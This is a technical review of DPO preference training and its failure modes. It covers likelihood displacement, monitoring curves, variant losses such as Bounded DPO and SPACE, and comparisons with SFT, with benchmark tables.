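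The closest evidence on fresh samples comes from reinforcement learning. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied GRPO, the method used in the earlier mathematics experiments. They sampled eight solutions per mathematics question from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect solutions. For each question, they made a single update from the same starting parameters and measured how much the log-probability of the correct solutions changed.

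The probability of the correct solutions hardly rose for many questions, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it fell for a significant share of them. Removing the incorrect solutions from the update often made the rise several times larger. The probability changed least where incorrect solutions were nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format. A variant of the CHES score for groups of solutions identified five of the ten most affected questions out of 57, while a random ranking would find fewer than two.

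This is compatible with the zero-mean property, which concerns averages over many samples, not the effect of eight solutions to one question. This also shows that fresh sampling does not solve the problem of similar responses for individual pairs. Samples from one model may even resemble each other more than responses from different sources do. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) gives a related theoretical result for agents that use search tools: incorrect responses push down the probability of correct ones more when they are similar to the correct ones, and also when they have a low likelihood themselves.

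A small rise in the likelihood of correct solutions is not necessarily a fault, because the likelihood of a sampled solution is a poor measure of the model's chance of solving the problem. Deng and colleagues include such marginal gains in what they call "lazy" likelihood displacement. Training on correct solutions alone raised their likelihood more than GRPO did, but the resulting model averaged 39.8 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1 per cent for GRPO.

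The programming experiments of Cai and colleagues also give reason to doubt that squeezing is harmful in itself. Among rejected programs from the same source, training with the less likely ones produced better students, although these should cause more squeezing. After SFT on verified answers, those students' most likely program was often correct, and moving probability towards it would have had an effect like lowering the sampling temperature. This would also explain why using smaller models' failures as rejected samples brought the accuracy of sampled answers closer to that of greedy decoding, but Cai and colleagues did not measure where the probability went.

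### What to record during a run

The same log-ratio curve can be normal under one sampling scheme and indicate a problem under another, because whether the log-ratio is positive or negative depends partly on where the responses came from.

| Plain samples from | Their mean log-ratio |
|---|---|
| The current policy | D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), never negative |
| The reference model | −D_KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), never positive |

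In fixed-chosen online DPO, the mean log-ratio of the fresh rejected responses should therefore be zero or slightly positive. If it becomes clearly negative, the samples do not come from the current policy. In two-sample online DPO, the average over winners and losers has to be positive, so their two curves in the training log cannot both average below zero. Displacement of the kind seen with stored pairs does not show up in these curves, and detecting it requires tracking responses that stay the same throughout training.

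A few hundred held-out prompts are enough for this, each with a stored good response, a stored poor one and an unrelated but fluent text. Several times per epoch, it is worth recording:

- the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, as two separate curves, along with the share of chosen responses whose log-ratio is negative;
- the margin and the distribution of βΔ on the training pairs;
- the KL divergence from the reference model, measured on fresh samples at temperature 1;
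- the log-probabilities of the held-out good responses and the unrelated texts;
- the log-probability of the most likely token at each position of the good responses;
- a sample of generated answers, with a direct test of any behaviour that must not deteriorate, such as refusals.

The combination of curves is more informative than any one of them.

| Pattern | Probable cause | What to check first |
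|---|---|---|
| Stored chosen and rejected responses both fall, margin grows | Displacement, harmful or benign | Which answers the model now generates |
| The same, while unrelated texts fall and the most likely tokens gain | Squeezing | How unlikely the rejected responses have become |
| Chosen log-ratio rises, then declines | Continued training on rejected responses that are already rare | The checkpoint at the peak, and the age of the samples |
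| "Fresh" rejected samples have a negative mean log-ratio | Stale or filtered samples | How often the run renews its samples, and from which weights |
| Chosen responses rise in training but fall on held-out prompts | Memorisation | The number of epochs |
| KL grows, held-out margin does not | Drift unrelated to the preferences | Learning rate, batch size and label quality |
| Log-ratios, margin and KL all stay near zero | The run has hardly moved | Learning rate, and β if the optimiser is SGD |

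No published threshold separates a harmless fall from a harmful one. The most direct evidence for using the chosen curve to select checkpoints comes from *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026), which compared 16 DPO configurations of a 9-billion-parameter customer-service agent. The configurations that kept the chosen reward positive improved the agent, while those with a negative chosen reward made it forget earlier abilities, even though their margins were larger. The study is small, with one model and 161 training pairs, but it fits the other evidence that the margin alone is a bad guide.

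When the curve for the chosen responses turns negative, the next step should depend on the quality of the generated answers. If they are still good, the policy may have shifted probability toward the best of the chosen responses. If they have become worse, the easiest remedies are to return to an earlier checkpoint, refresh the rejected samples more often, or remove pairs whose responses are nearly the same. If these fail, it may be necessary to change the loss to limit how strongly it lowers the probability of the rejected response.

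## Changing the loss to limit the rejected term

DPO multiplies the scores of the chosen and the rejected response by the same coefficient, β times the pair weight. Most proposed changes to the loss make the two coefficients unequal. Some raise the chosen coefficient by adding SFT on the chosen response, and others shrink the rejected one. If A is the coefficient of the chosen score and B that of the rejected score, a training step moves the parameters along A · s(y_w) − B · s(y_l). The condition under which a step lowers the chosen response then becomes

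s(y_w) · s(y_l) > (A/B) · ‖s(y_w)‖²

DPO has A/B = 1. A higher ratio means that fewer pairs meet the condition.

In the table, f_w and f_l are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Each loss is −log σ(u) with its own u, and the pair weight w is σ(−u).

| Loss | u | A (chosen) | B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β(f_w − f_l) | βw | βw |
| DPO+NLL | as DPO, with a separate SFT term of weight α | βw + α | βw |
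| DPO-Positive, if f_w < 0 | β((1 + λ)f_w − f_l) | (1 + λ)βw | βw |
| Bounded DPO | β(f_w − log(λe^(f_l) + 1 − λ)) | βw | βw · λe^(f_l) / (λe^(f_l) + 1 − λ) |
| DPO-Shift | β(f_w − c·f_l) | βw | cβw |
| Gradient-Gated DPO | β(f_w − g·f_l) | βw | gβw |
| SquaredPO | β(f_w·e^(−f_w) − f_l·e^(−f_l)) | βw(1 − f_w)e^(−f_w) | βw(1 − f_l)e^(−f_l) |
| GAW-PO | as DPO, with a weight ω on each rejected token | βw | ωβw, token by token |

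The experiments described here all used stored pairs, so the statements about fresh samples are deductions from these gradients.

### Adding SFT on the chosen response

DPO+NLL adds α times the SFT loss (the negative log-likelihood, or NLL) on the chosen response. Cho and colleagues point out that this term easily dominates. At the common setting of β = 0.1 and α = 1, the DPO part of the chosen coefficient cannot exceed 0.1, because the pair weight cannot exceed 1. The DPO part is 0.05 at the start of training, so the SFT part is 20 times as large, and this ratio rises to 84 at βΔ = 2. The SFT part stays constant, whereas DPO stops training on a pair once its margin is large enough.

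The weight α on the added negative log-likelihood (NLL) term is hard to set. In maps of the loss for a single pair, α = 0.01 and α = 0.1 left DPO's behaviour almost unchanged, α = 1 gave the intended behaviour, and α = 10 drove the policy far from the reference model. When a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained for 100 epochs on one per cent of UltraFeedback, DPO+NLL pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 1 and, like plain DPO, ended far from the reference model. So many epochs on so little data exaggerate the effect, but the result shows that nothing in the NLL term limits how far it raises that probability.

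The rejected coefficient is unchanged, so the rejected response's log-probability can still fall without limit. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA, an SFT term of weight 0.5 and a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens. Across eight seeds, the chosen log-ratio ended close to zero, while the rejected log-ratio fell to about −14 nats per token and accounted for more than 96 per cent of the margin. These values come from the 4-bit arithmetic used in training. At higher precision, the margin was less than half as large.

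Keeping the chosen responses stable did not prevent damage to the model's other abilities. Accuracy hardly changed at extracting fields from company filings, but it fell by 3.5 points at writing tool calls and by 30 points on a task that required one of five short labels. Most of the chosen responses were long analytical prose, so the SFT term may have contributed to the drop on the short-label task. Yuan ran no control without the SFT term and does not attribute the damage to either part of the loss function.

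### Penalising a fall below the reference

DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. The penalty makes the weight on the chosen score 1 + λ times the weight on the rejected score. For the pair with log-ratios of −1 (chosen) and −9 (rejected) at β = 0.1, DPO gives both scores a weight of 0.31, while DPO-Positive with λ = 5 gives the chosen score a weight of 2.55 and the rejected score a weight of 0.43. The rejected score's weight also rises because the penalty reduces the effective margin, which increases the weight on the whole pair.

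Once the chosen response's probability is back at its reference level, DPO-Positive's loss reverts to ordinary DPO. If DPO tends to lower that probability, switching between the two losses should keep it near the reference level. Cho and colleagues saw this for one prompt in a toy network with four prompts and four responses to each. DPO-Positive left the chosen response's probability almost unchanged, while a response outside the training data became more likely. They object that training can still bring the loss towards its minimum by eliminating the rejected response alone. In their Qwen run, however, the chosen responses became more likely and the policy stayed close to the reference model, so the objection may matter little in practice.

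### Bounding what the rejected response can contribute

Bounded DPO, the proposal of Cho and colleagues, replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture:

π_mix(y_l | x) = λ · π_θ(y_l | x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l | x)

The mixture gives the rejected response at least 1 − λ times its reference probability, however unlikely the policy makes it. At the preferred setting of λ = 0.5, the rejected response can add at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the margin. At β = 0.1, reducing its probability under the policy to zero lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.659. Any further reduction has to come from the chosen response.

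This also gives a lower bound on the chosen probability. At the start of training u is zero. If the loss never rises above its starting value, u never becomes negative, and therefore

f_w ≥ log(λe^(f_l) + 1 − λ) ≥ log(1 − λ)

The policy's probability of the chosen response thus stays above 1 − λ times its reference probability. At λ = 0.5, the probability can at most halve, which is a very small change for a whole response. The proof covers a dataset with a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, and the guarantee no longer holds for that pair.

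At λ = 0.5, the rejected coefficient in Bounded DPO is half the chosen one at the start of training, about an eighth of it when the rejected log-ratio reaches −2, and less than one per cent of it at −5. A 300-token response reaches −5 when its log-probability falls by an average of only 0.017 nats per token. On stored pairs, Bounded DPO therefore soon becomes SFT on the chosen responses, with less weight on each response as the model learns it.

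The benchmark results favour it slightly. The table shows Qwen2.5 models' scores in per cent, on IFEval after training on UltraFeedback and on GSM8K after training on a dataset of reasoning problems.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

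Bounded DPO has the highest score in every column, and in a separate test it beat DPO at every λ tried. But each number comes from one training run. IFEval has 541 prompts and GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard errors are roughly 1 to 2 points, about as large as the differences between the scores.

### Scaling the rejected term down

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected log-ratio by a factor c between 0 and 1, either fixed or changing linearly during training. They show that one step of the new loss leaves the mean log-probability of the chosen responses higher than a DPO step would by (1 − c) times a weighted average of s(y_w) · s(y_l). For a Llama 3 8B model after SFT, this inner product was positive for 71 per cent of the pairs in UltraFeedback's test set, so the change usually makes the chosen response more probable than it would be under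 DPO. It also reduces the margin between chosen and rejected responses, so they recommend a factor close to 1. They report better results than DPO on MT-Bench for some settings.

A factor close to 1 may do too little. In the Pythia-410M experiments of Mouiche and Bahi, DPO-Shift barely reduced the fall of the chosen responses. Their own proposal, Gradient-Gated DPO, sets the factor separately for each pair and updates it as the policy changes:

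g = σ( 50 · (s − τ) )

Here s is either the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities under the current policy, with the threshold τ = 0.10, or their tenth percentile, with τ = 0.005. The gate g weakens the push against the rejected response when that response is already unlikely, which is where the squeezing described earlier is worst. The optimiser treats g as a constant. The gate also keeps the effective margin smaller, so the pair's weight stays higher and the model keeps training on the chosen response.

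The next table shows changes in mean log-probability, in nats, after training on 5,000 pairs. IPO and Cal-DPO are existing losses that set finite targets, IPO for the margin and Cal-DPO for the individual log-ratios.

| Loss | Margin | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
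| Gated, geometric mean | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated, tenth percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Gating reversed the fall of the chosen responses and kept more than half of DPO's margin. In all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, the chosen responses ended above their starting level. But Cal-DPO did nearly as well without a gate. The percentile gate has a floor of 0.44, so it never removes more than 56 per cent of the rejected term. Scaling that term by a fixed factor of about one half would help test whether the gate has to vary with each response.

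There is less evidence that the resulting models are better. Gated versions won 52 to 69 per cent of comparisons with their ungated counterparts when two language models acted as judges, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi leave evaluation on standard benchmarks to future work.

### Replacing the KL divergence

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the objective from which DPO follows. The KL penalty belongs to a family of divergences with the form

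Σ π_ref(y | x) · h( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where h(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. Other choices of h also lead to a DPO-like loss, with the derivative h′ of the probability ratio in place of the log-ratio. For this to work, h′ has to go to minus infinity as the ratio approaches zero.

A second condition concerns displacement. The loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so it is equally consistent with an objective that regularises only those responses. If h has its minimum at a ratio below 1, and some response outside the dataset is at least as good as those in it, the optimum of this restricted objective lowers the probability of every response in the dataset, including the chosen one. For the KL divergence, the minimum is at 1/e, so the log-probability of each response falls by at least 1 nat. The paper calls h displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or above.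 It proves that this condition is necessary to avoid the fall in probability, but does not prove that it is sufficient.

SquaredPO uses h(t) = (log t)²/2, which is smallest at t = 1. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with it on summaries of Reddit posts, using LoRA and β = 0.01, chosen responses still lost probability, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme drops disappeared. The table shows the percentage win rates over the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.

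| Epochs | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 34.7 |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but barely improved on the starting model, and its formula suggests two reasons. First, the factor (1 − f_w)e^(−f_w) reaches zero at a log-ratio of 1 and is negative beyond that, so the loss stops raising the probability of a chosen response once the response is e times as likely as under the reference model. Second, at β = 0.01, a rejected response with a log-ratio of −6 contributes about 24 to u, compared with 0.06 under DPO, and the larger value makes the pair weight practically zero. The β of 0.01 was a standard choice for DPO and was not tuned for SquaredPO, and a lower value might allow more learning.

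### Weighting individual tokens

A rejected response usually contains many tokens that would also suit a good answer. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, weaken the penalty on such tokens. Before training, they compute the gradient of each rejected token's log-probability and take its inner product with two directions: the gradient of the paired chosen response and the average gradient of all chosen responses. The larger product is the token's alignment score. After dividing by the largest absolute score in the response, they set

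ω = σ( −normalised score )

Normalised scores lie between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The penalty therefore falls by more than a quarter for every rejected token, and by almost three quarters for the most strongly aligned ones. The gradients come from a small adapter attached to the model, because computing them for all parameters would take too many computing resources.

Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT was trained on about 209,000 pairs, and scores were averaged over 11 benchmarks. With β = 0.1, GAW-PO scored 41.99 and DPO 41.02, compared with 39.86 for the starting model. One reasoning benchmark and one programming benchmark account for nearly three quarters of GAW-PO's gain over DPO. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GAW-PO scored 3.5 points lower than DPO.

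DPO and GAW-PO differ much more in the sweep over β. With the learning rate fixed at 0.00001, DPO performed best near β = 0.02 and got sharply worse below it, losing almost all of its performance by β = 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and reached 47.82 at β = 0.002, better than DPO at any value in the sweep. Random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse, so the smaller average penalty does not explain the whole effect.

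The optimiser was a form of AdamW, which largely cancels β's effect on step size, so the sweep mostly varies regularisation. But the learning rate was 20 times the peak rate in Pan and colleagues' fixed-chosen run, and a lower rate might allow a smaller β without token weights. Computing the token weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a full training run, although later runs on the same pairs can reuse them.

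### The same pair under each loss

The table compares the losses on the earlier one-parameter model, which answers "No", "Never" or "Yes" with initial probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. It shows where long training with each loss would end at β = 0.1.

| Loss | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| SFT alone | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| DPO+NLL, α = 1 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
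| DPO+NLL, α = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| DPO-Shift, c = 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO-Shift, c = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Gated, geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| SquaredPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| GAW-PO | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

With α = 1, DPO+NLL ends almost where SFT does, and the rejected answer nearly doubles in probability because it shares the parameter with the chosen one. DPO-Positive does not move. Bounded DPO first lowers "No" and then stops well within its guarantee. A DPO-Shift factor of 0.9 only delays the collapse to "Yes". SquaredPO also fails despite meeting the condition on h, which confirms that the condition is not sufficient. In practice, its pair weight would fall almost to zero while "No" still had a probability of about 0.1.

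None of the losses makes "No" more likely and "Never" less likely, because one parameter cannot do both. A real network has far more parameters, but it may be nearly as limited when two responses are similar. Removing such pairs from the data may then help more than any change to the loss.

### What changes with fresh rejected samples

Fixed-chosen online DPO behaves roughly like SFT with a KL penalty of strength β/2, and each remedy alters this differently.

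Adding an SFT term brings the run much closer to SFT. The strength of the KL penalty relative to the SFT loss becomes

(β²/4) / (β/2 + α)

At β = 0.1 and α = 1, this is about 0.002 instead of 0.05. The rejected samples then add little except noise, and generating them still takes compute. DPO-Positive has no effect on a chosen response whose probability stays above its value under the reference model, as most should in such a run. DPO-Shift leaves the average first step unchanged and multiplies the later pull by c².

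Under Bounded DPO, stored rejected responses drop out of the gradient as they become unlikely. Fresh ones have a non-negative mean log-ratio, so the loss keeps lowering them, especially those that have gained probability. This pulls the policy towards the reference. While the log-ratios are below about 1 in absolute value, the pull has a strength of about 0.26 at λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, five times that of DPO. SquaredPO instead lowers responses that have lost probability more than those that have gained it, so its rejected term pushes the policy away from the reference. Its chosen term counteracts this because it stops raising a response once the log-ratio reaches 1.

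The geometric-mean gate would rarely have much effect on fresh samples. A response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.2 has a gate of 0.99, and a model's own samples usually have a higher mean. GAW-PO would need new gradients for every sample, at about one GPU-second each, but its rejected half would no longer average to zero at the first step. Tokens aligned with the chosen response receive a weaker penalty, so on average the rejected half would tend to favour that response.

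In two-sample online DPO, if the rejected term is shrunk, the chosen and rejected terms no longer fully cancel the bias from a sampling temperature below 1. With c = 0.5, half of this bias remains and gradually sharpens the policy, even if the judge's verdicts are random.

An SFT term on the winners has a larger effect. Suppose only two responses are possible and the judge prefers the better one with probability p. Training stops when

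σ(βδ) = p + (α/β)(p − 1/2)

where δ is the difference between their log-ratios. At β = 0.1 and α = 1, the right-hand side exceeds 1 as soon as p exceeds 0.55. No finite difference then balances the judge's preference, and the policy concentrates on the better response as if there were no reference model.

### Twenty variants in one comparison

The papers above each tested a new loss against DPO in their own setting. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants using the same code and data. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct (1.5 billion parameters) five times with each method, using its default settings, and tested the results on GSM8K. Because 19 comparisons make at least one false positive likely, Li applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19 to get 0.0026.

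| Loss | Accuracy (%) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.62 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| DPO | 49.76 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.23 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

Only SimPO, which drops the reference model, differed significantly from DPO at the corrected threshold, and it did worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss changes the score by about 1 point and that practitioners can safely use standard DPO.

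The test could not have reliably detected a real gain of 3 or 4 points. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across its five runs, so DPO-Positive would have needed a lead of almost 6 points to pass. Twelve of the 20 variants also had identical final losses in all five runs, because the code did not pass the seed to the component that orders the data. Those runs may not be independent repetitions.

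DPO-Positive is the only remedy discussed here that the comparison included. It came second to ORPO, which builds a preference term into SFT. This could be because losses that favour the chosen response had an advantage with this model, since plain SFT scored 54.4 per cent and DPO 49.1 in separate runs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 83.9 per cent and SFT 76.4, so changing the loss to favour the chosen response might have made that model worse.

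If displacement is harming a run on stored pairs, DPO-Positive and Bounded DPO take the least extra compute to try, because they use only log-probabilities that DPO already computes. A run with fresh rejected samples should rarely need either. If its chosen responses become steadily less likely, the samples are worth checking first, because a new loss could hide a fault in them without correcting it.

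## Testing a run against SFT on the chosen responses

The most direct test of what rejected samples contribute is to train a second model on the same chosen responses without them. Pan and colleagues did this to test their theorem that fixed-chosen online DPO is roughly SFT with a small KL penalty. They trained one copy of the Tulu-3 8B SFT model with online DPO and another with continued SFT, both on the best-tier responses from each of two datasets. They averaged the scores over three random seeds.

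| Dataset | Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Open Assistant 2 | SFT | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Online DPO | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
| UltraFeedback | SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

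SFT on the chosen responses alone produces most of online DPO's improvement. On UltraFeedback, SFT raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 23.1 points and online DPO raised it by 24.9. Online DPO scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons, which looks like a small, consistent advantage, although Pan and colleagues describe the two methods' results as nearly identical.

### How far the small differences can be trusted

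The ten comparisons amount to only two independent ones, because the five scores for each dataset come from the same models. If each of the two were a coin toss, online DPO would win both a quarter of the time. With ten independent coin tosses, it would win nine or more about 1 per cent of the time.

The paper does not report how much results vary between seeds. With three runs per method, the standard error of a difference is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of a single run. The lead of 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 is therefore at least two standard errors only if the standard deviation of single runs is below about 1.1 points. Li's five DPO runs on a smaller model had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on GSM8K.

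The two methods also had different peak learning rates, 5 × 10⁻⁷ for online DPO and 10⁻⁶ for SFT. AdamW largely cancels the factor β/2, so the higher rate gave SFT larger steps. Noise from the rejected samples would also have shortened the DPO steps along the average gradient, by a factor of about 1.4 if the rejected scores are as noisy as the chosen ones. Early in training, SFT may therefore have moved nearly three times as far as DPO in the shared direction. A lower SFT rate might have closed the gap, or a higher DPO rate might have widened it.

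In the stored-pair runs, which used the same chosen responses, DPO with worst-tier rejected responses beat SFT by 1.3 points on Open Assistant 2 and 2.6 on UltraFeedback, averaged over the five benchmarks. Online DPO led by only 0.3 and 0.7 points, ending much closer to SFT, as the theorem predicts. This comparison is better evidence for the theorem than the small gaps alone, but the schedule for renewing the rejected samples is unknown, which leaves some doubt about what the runs tested. The experiment cannot show whether online DPO has a real advantage of about a point.

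### SPIN, where SFT had stopped helping

An older experiment seems to show that the model's own samples contribute much more. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced SPIN, which uses the responses in an SFT dataset as chosen and the model's own responses to the same prompts as rejected. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained for one epoch on UltraChat200k, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. SPIN used 50,000 prompts from this dataset. For comparison, they trained the same model for another epoch of SFT on the full dataset.

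| Training | Average of six benchmarks | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| Another epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |

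SPIN improved the average by 5.0 points, while SFT lowered it by 0.9. GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of SPIN's gain. One of the paper's examples suggests that the model may have learned to disclose when it lacks current figures. Asked how people in Southampton commute, the starting model gave exact but invented percentages, whereas the dataset's answer began with a statement that it had no current figures. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer began the same way.

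These results are consistent with the theorem because SPIN does not meet its conditions. The model generates all its rejected responses at the start of a round and then trains on them for two epochs. With 50,000 pairs and batches of 64, the first round makes about 1,560 updates without regenerating any samples. As the policy changes, these samples increasingly push it away from the model that generated them, which SFT does not do.

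Later rounds differ more from SFT. Chen and colleagues combined each round's new samples with those from the previous round, so half of the rejected responses came from an older model. Even the first step of a later round is therefore not an SFT step on average, because it also pushes the policy away from the older model, with a coefficient of β/4.

The SFT baseline may also have been weak. Its single epoch covered all 200,000 dialogues, while the first round of SPIN went through 50,000 chosen responses twice, so the two runs were not trained on the same chosen text. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with SFT for three epochs, and the second and third epochs improved the average by less than a point. SFT had plateaued, but the 0.9-point fall may be partly due to how the additional epoch was run.

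The shrinking gains in later rounds are also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues take them as a sign that the model was approaching its limit, but they cut the peak learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ for the last two rounds and raised β from 0.1 to 5 for the last one. Both adjustments would have made the model change less, even if it still had something to learn.

### Instability in SPIN and two proposed repairs

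Later work found SPIN less reliable. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran SPIN for five rounds on the Mistral 7B base model and compared it with their own method, also called SPACE. Both methods used 50,000 responses from UltraChat200k. Scores were averaged over ten benchmarks.

| Round | SPIN, average | SPIN, GSM8K | SPACE, average | SPACE, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.42 | 37.68 | 48.42 | 37.68 |
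| 1 | 48.51 | 38.29 | 50.18 | 41.32 |
| 2 | 47.82 | 32.85 | 51.48 | 45.41 |
| 3 | 49.33 | 40.26 | 51.83 | 45.55 |
| 4 | 48.61 | 34.87 | 52.03 | 45.84 |
| 5 | 48.57 | 34.70 | 52.43 | 46.02 |

SPIN's average score peaked in the third round and then declined, and its GSM8K score rose and fell by as much as 7 points between rounds. In the first round, SPIN lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, and the margin grew because the probability of the rejected ones fell faster.

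Wang and colleagues attribute the instability to a vanishing signal. If the generated response is identical to the chosen one, the margin is zero and the loss is the same for every policy. This is true of a single pair, but it does not follow for a whole dataset. When the model's responses have the same distribution as the chosen ones, most pairs still contain two different texts. Chen and colleagues prove that the SPIN loss then has its minimum at the current policy. Any policy that changes the log-ratios unevenly therefore has a higher loss.

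Another possible cause is overshooting, which a small β can produce when samples change once per round. Real rounds stop far short of minimising the loss, but the alternating GSM8K scores are consistent with mild overshooting.

SPACE replaces the comparison within each pair with two separate classifications. With one generated response for each chosen one, its loss is

L_SPACE = −E[ log σ( f(y_w) ) + log σ( −f(y_l) ) ]

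where the log-ratios f compare the policy with the previous round's model. The score of the chosen response gets the weight σ(−f(y_w)) and that of the rejected response gets σ(f(y_l)). Training therefore stops pushing down a rejected response once it has become unlikely, and pushes a chosen response up harder if its probability has fallen. In the experiments, the chosen responses gained probability.

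This is the noise-contrastive loss that Goodfellow analysed, so each round starts with half the SFT gradient on average. For an unconstrained policy, the loss is minimised when the policy matches the chosen distribution, so a completed round would not overshoot it. The SPIN loss has the same minimum at β = 1. Running SPIN with β = 1 would help to show how much of the improvement comes from the separate weights and how much from avoiding a small β.

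Using more rejected samples made little difference to SPACE's final average score. With three generated responses per chosen response, SPACE averaged 51.25 after the first round, compared with 50.18 with one. By the third round both settings averaged 51.83, although a round took 11.3 hours with three samples and 4.0 hours with one. Wang and colleagues also report that SPACE with 50,000 chosen responses did better than SFT with 200,000.

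Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, add a third response y₀, which the initial model writes before training. If y′ is the current round's sample and ℓ(u) = −log σ(u), the loss is

L = E[ ℓ( α log π_θ(y_w | x) − α log π_θ(y′ | x) ) + b · ℓ( α log π_θ(y′ | x) − α log π_θ(y₀ | x) ) ]

The constant α scales the log-probabilities, and b weights the second term. The current sample is the rejected response in the first term and the chosen one in the second, so the loss still favours later models over the initial one when the first comparison provides little further training signal. In the first round, however, y′ and y₀ come from the same model, so the second comparison contains no information about quality.

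Because the loss has no reference model, a fresh rejected sample has a different effect. Repeating the linear expansion for the first term gives a pull towards higher entropy instead of the KL penalty. In the reported experiments, training on 50,000 annotated responses matched or exceeded SFT on the full 200,000 and was more stable than SPIN.

SPIN and its successors show that a model's own samples can help where more SFT does not, at least when training reuses the same samples for a whole round. They do not show what would happen if the model generated new samples at every step.

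### An ability that SFT did not produce

Average benchmark scores can miss something that only one method teaches. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) may provide an example. In its experiments, researchers add a steering vector, a direction that represents a concept such as "bread", to a model's internal activations, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. To do well, the model must say yes more often with an injection than without one.

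To find out which part of training produces this ability, the researchers fine-tuned the SFT version of OLMo-3.1-32B with LoRA on 5,000 preference pairs for one epoch. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points.

| Training | Detections minus false positives |
|---|---|
| None (official SFT model) | −11.5 ± 2.4 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 ± 1.6 |
| Margin loss with an explicit KL penalty | +14.3 ± 1.6 |
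| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 ± 2.1 |
| DPO, shuffled pairs | +0.6 ± 2.8 |
| DPO, reversed pairs | −21.8 ± 3.2 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | −13.5 ± 3.6 |
| SFT on the chosen responses with a KL penalty | −15.6 ± 3.6 |
| SFT on the rejected responses | −16.2 ± 3.6 |

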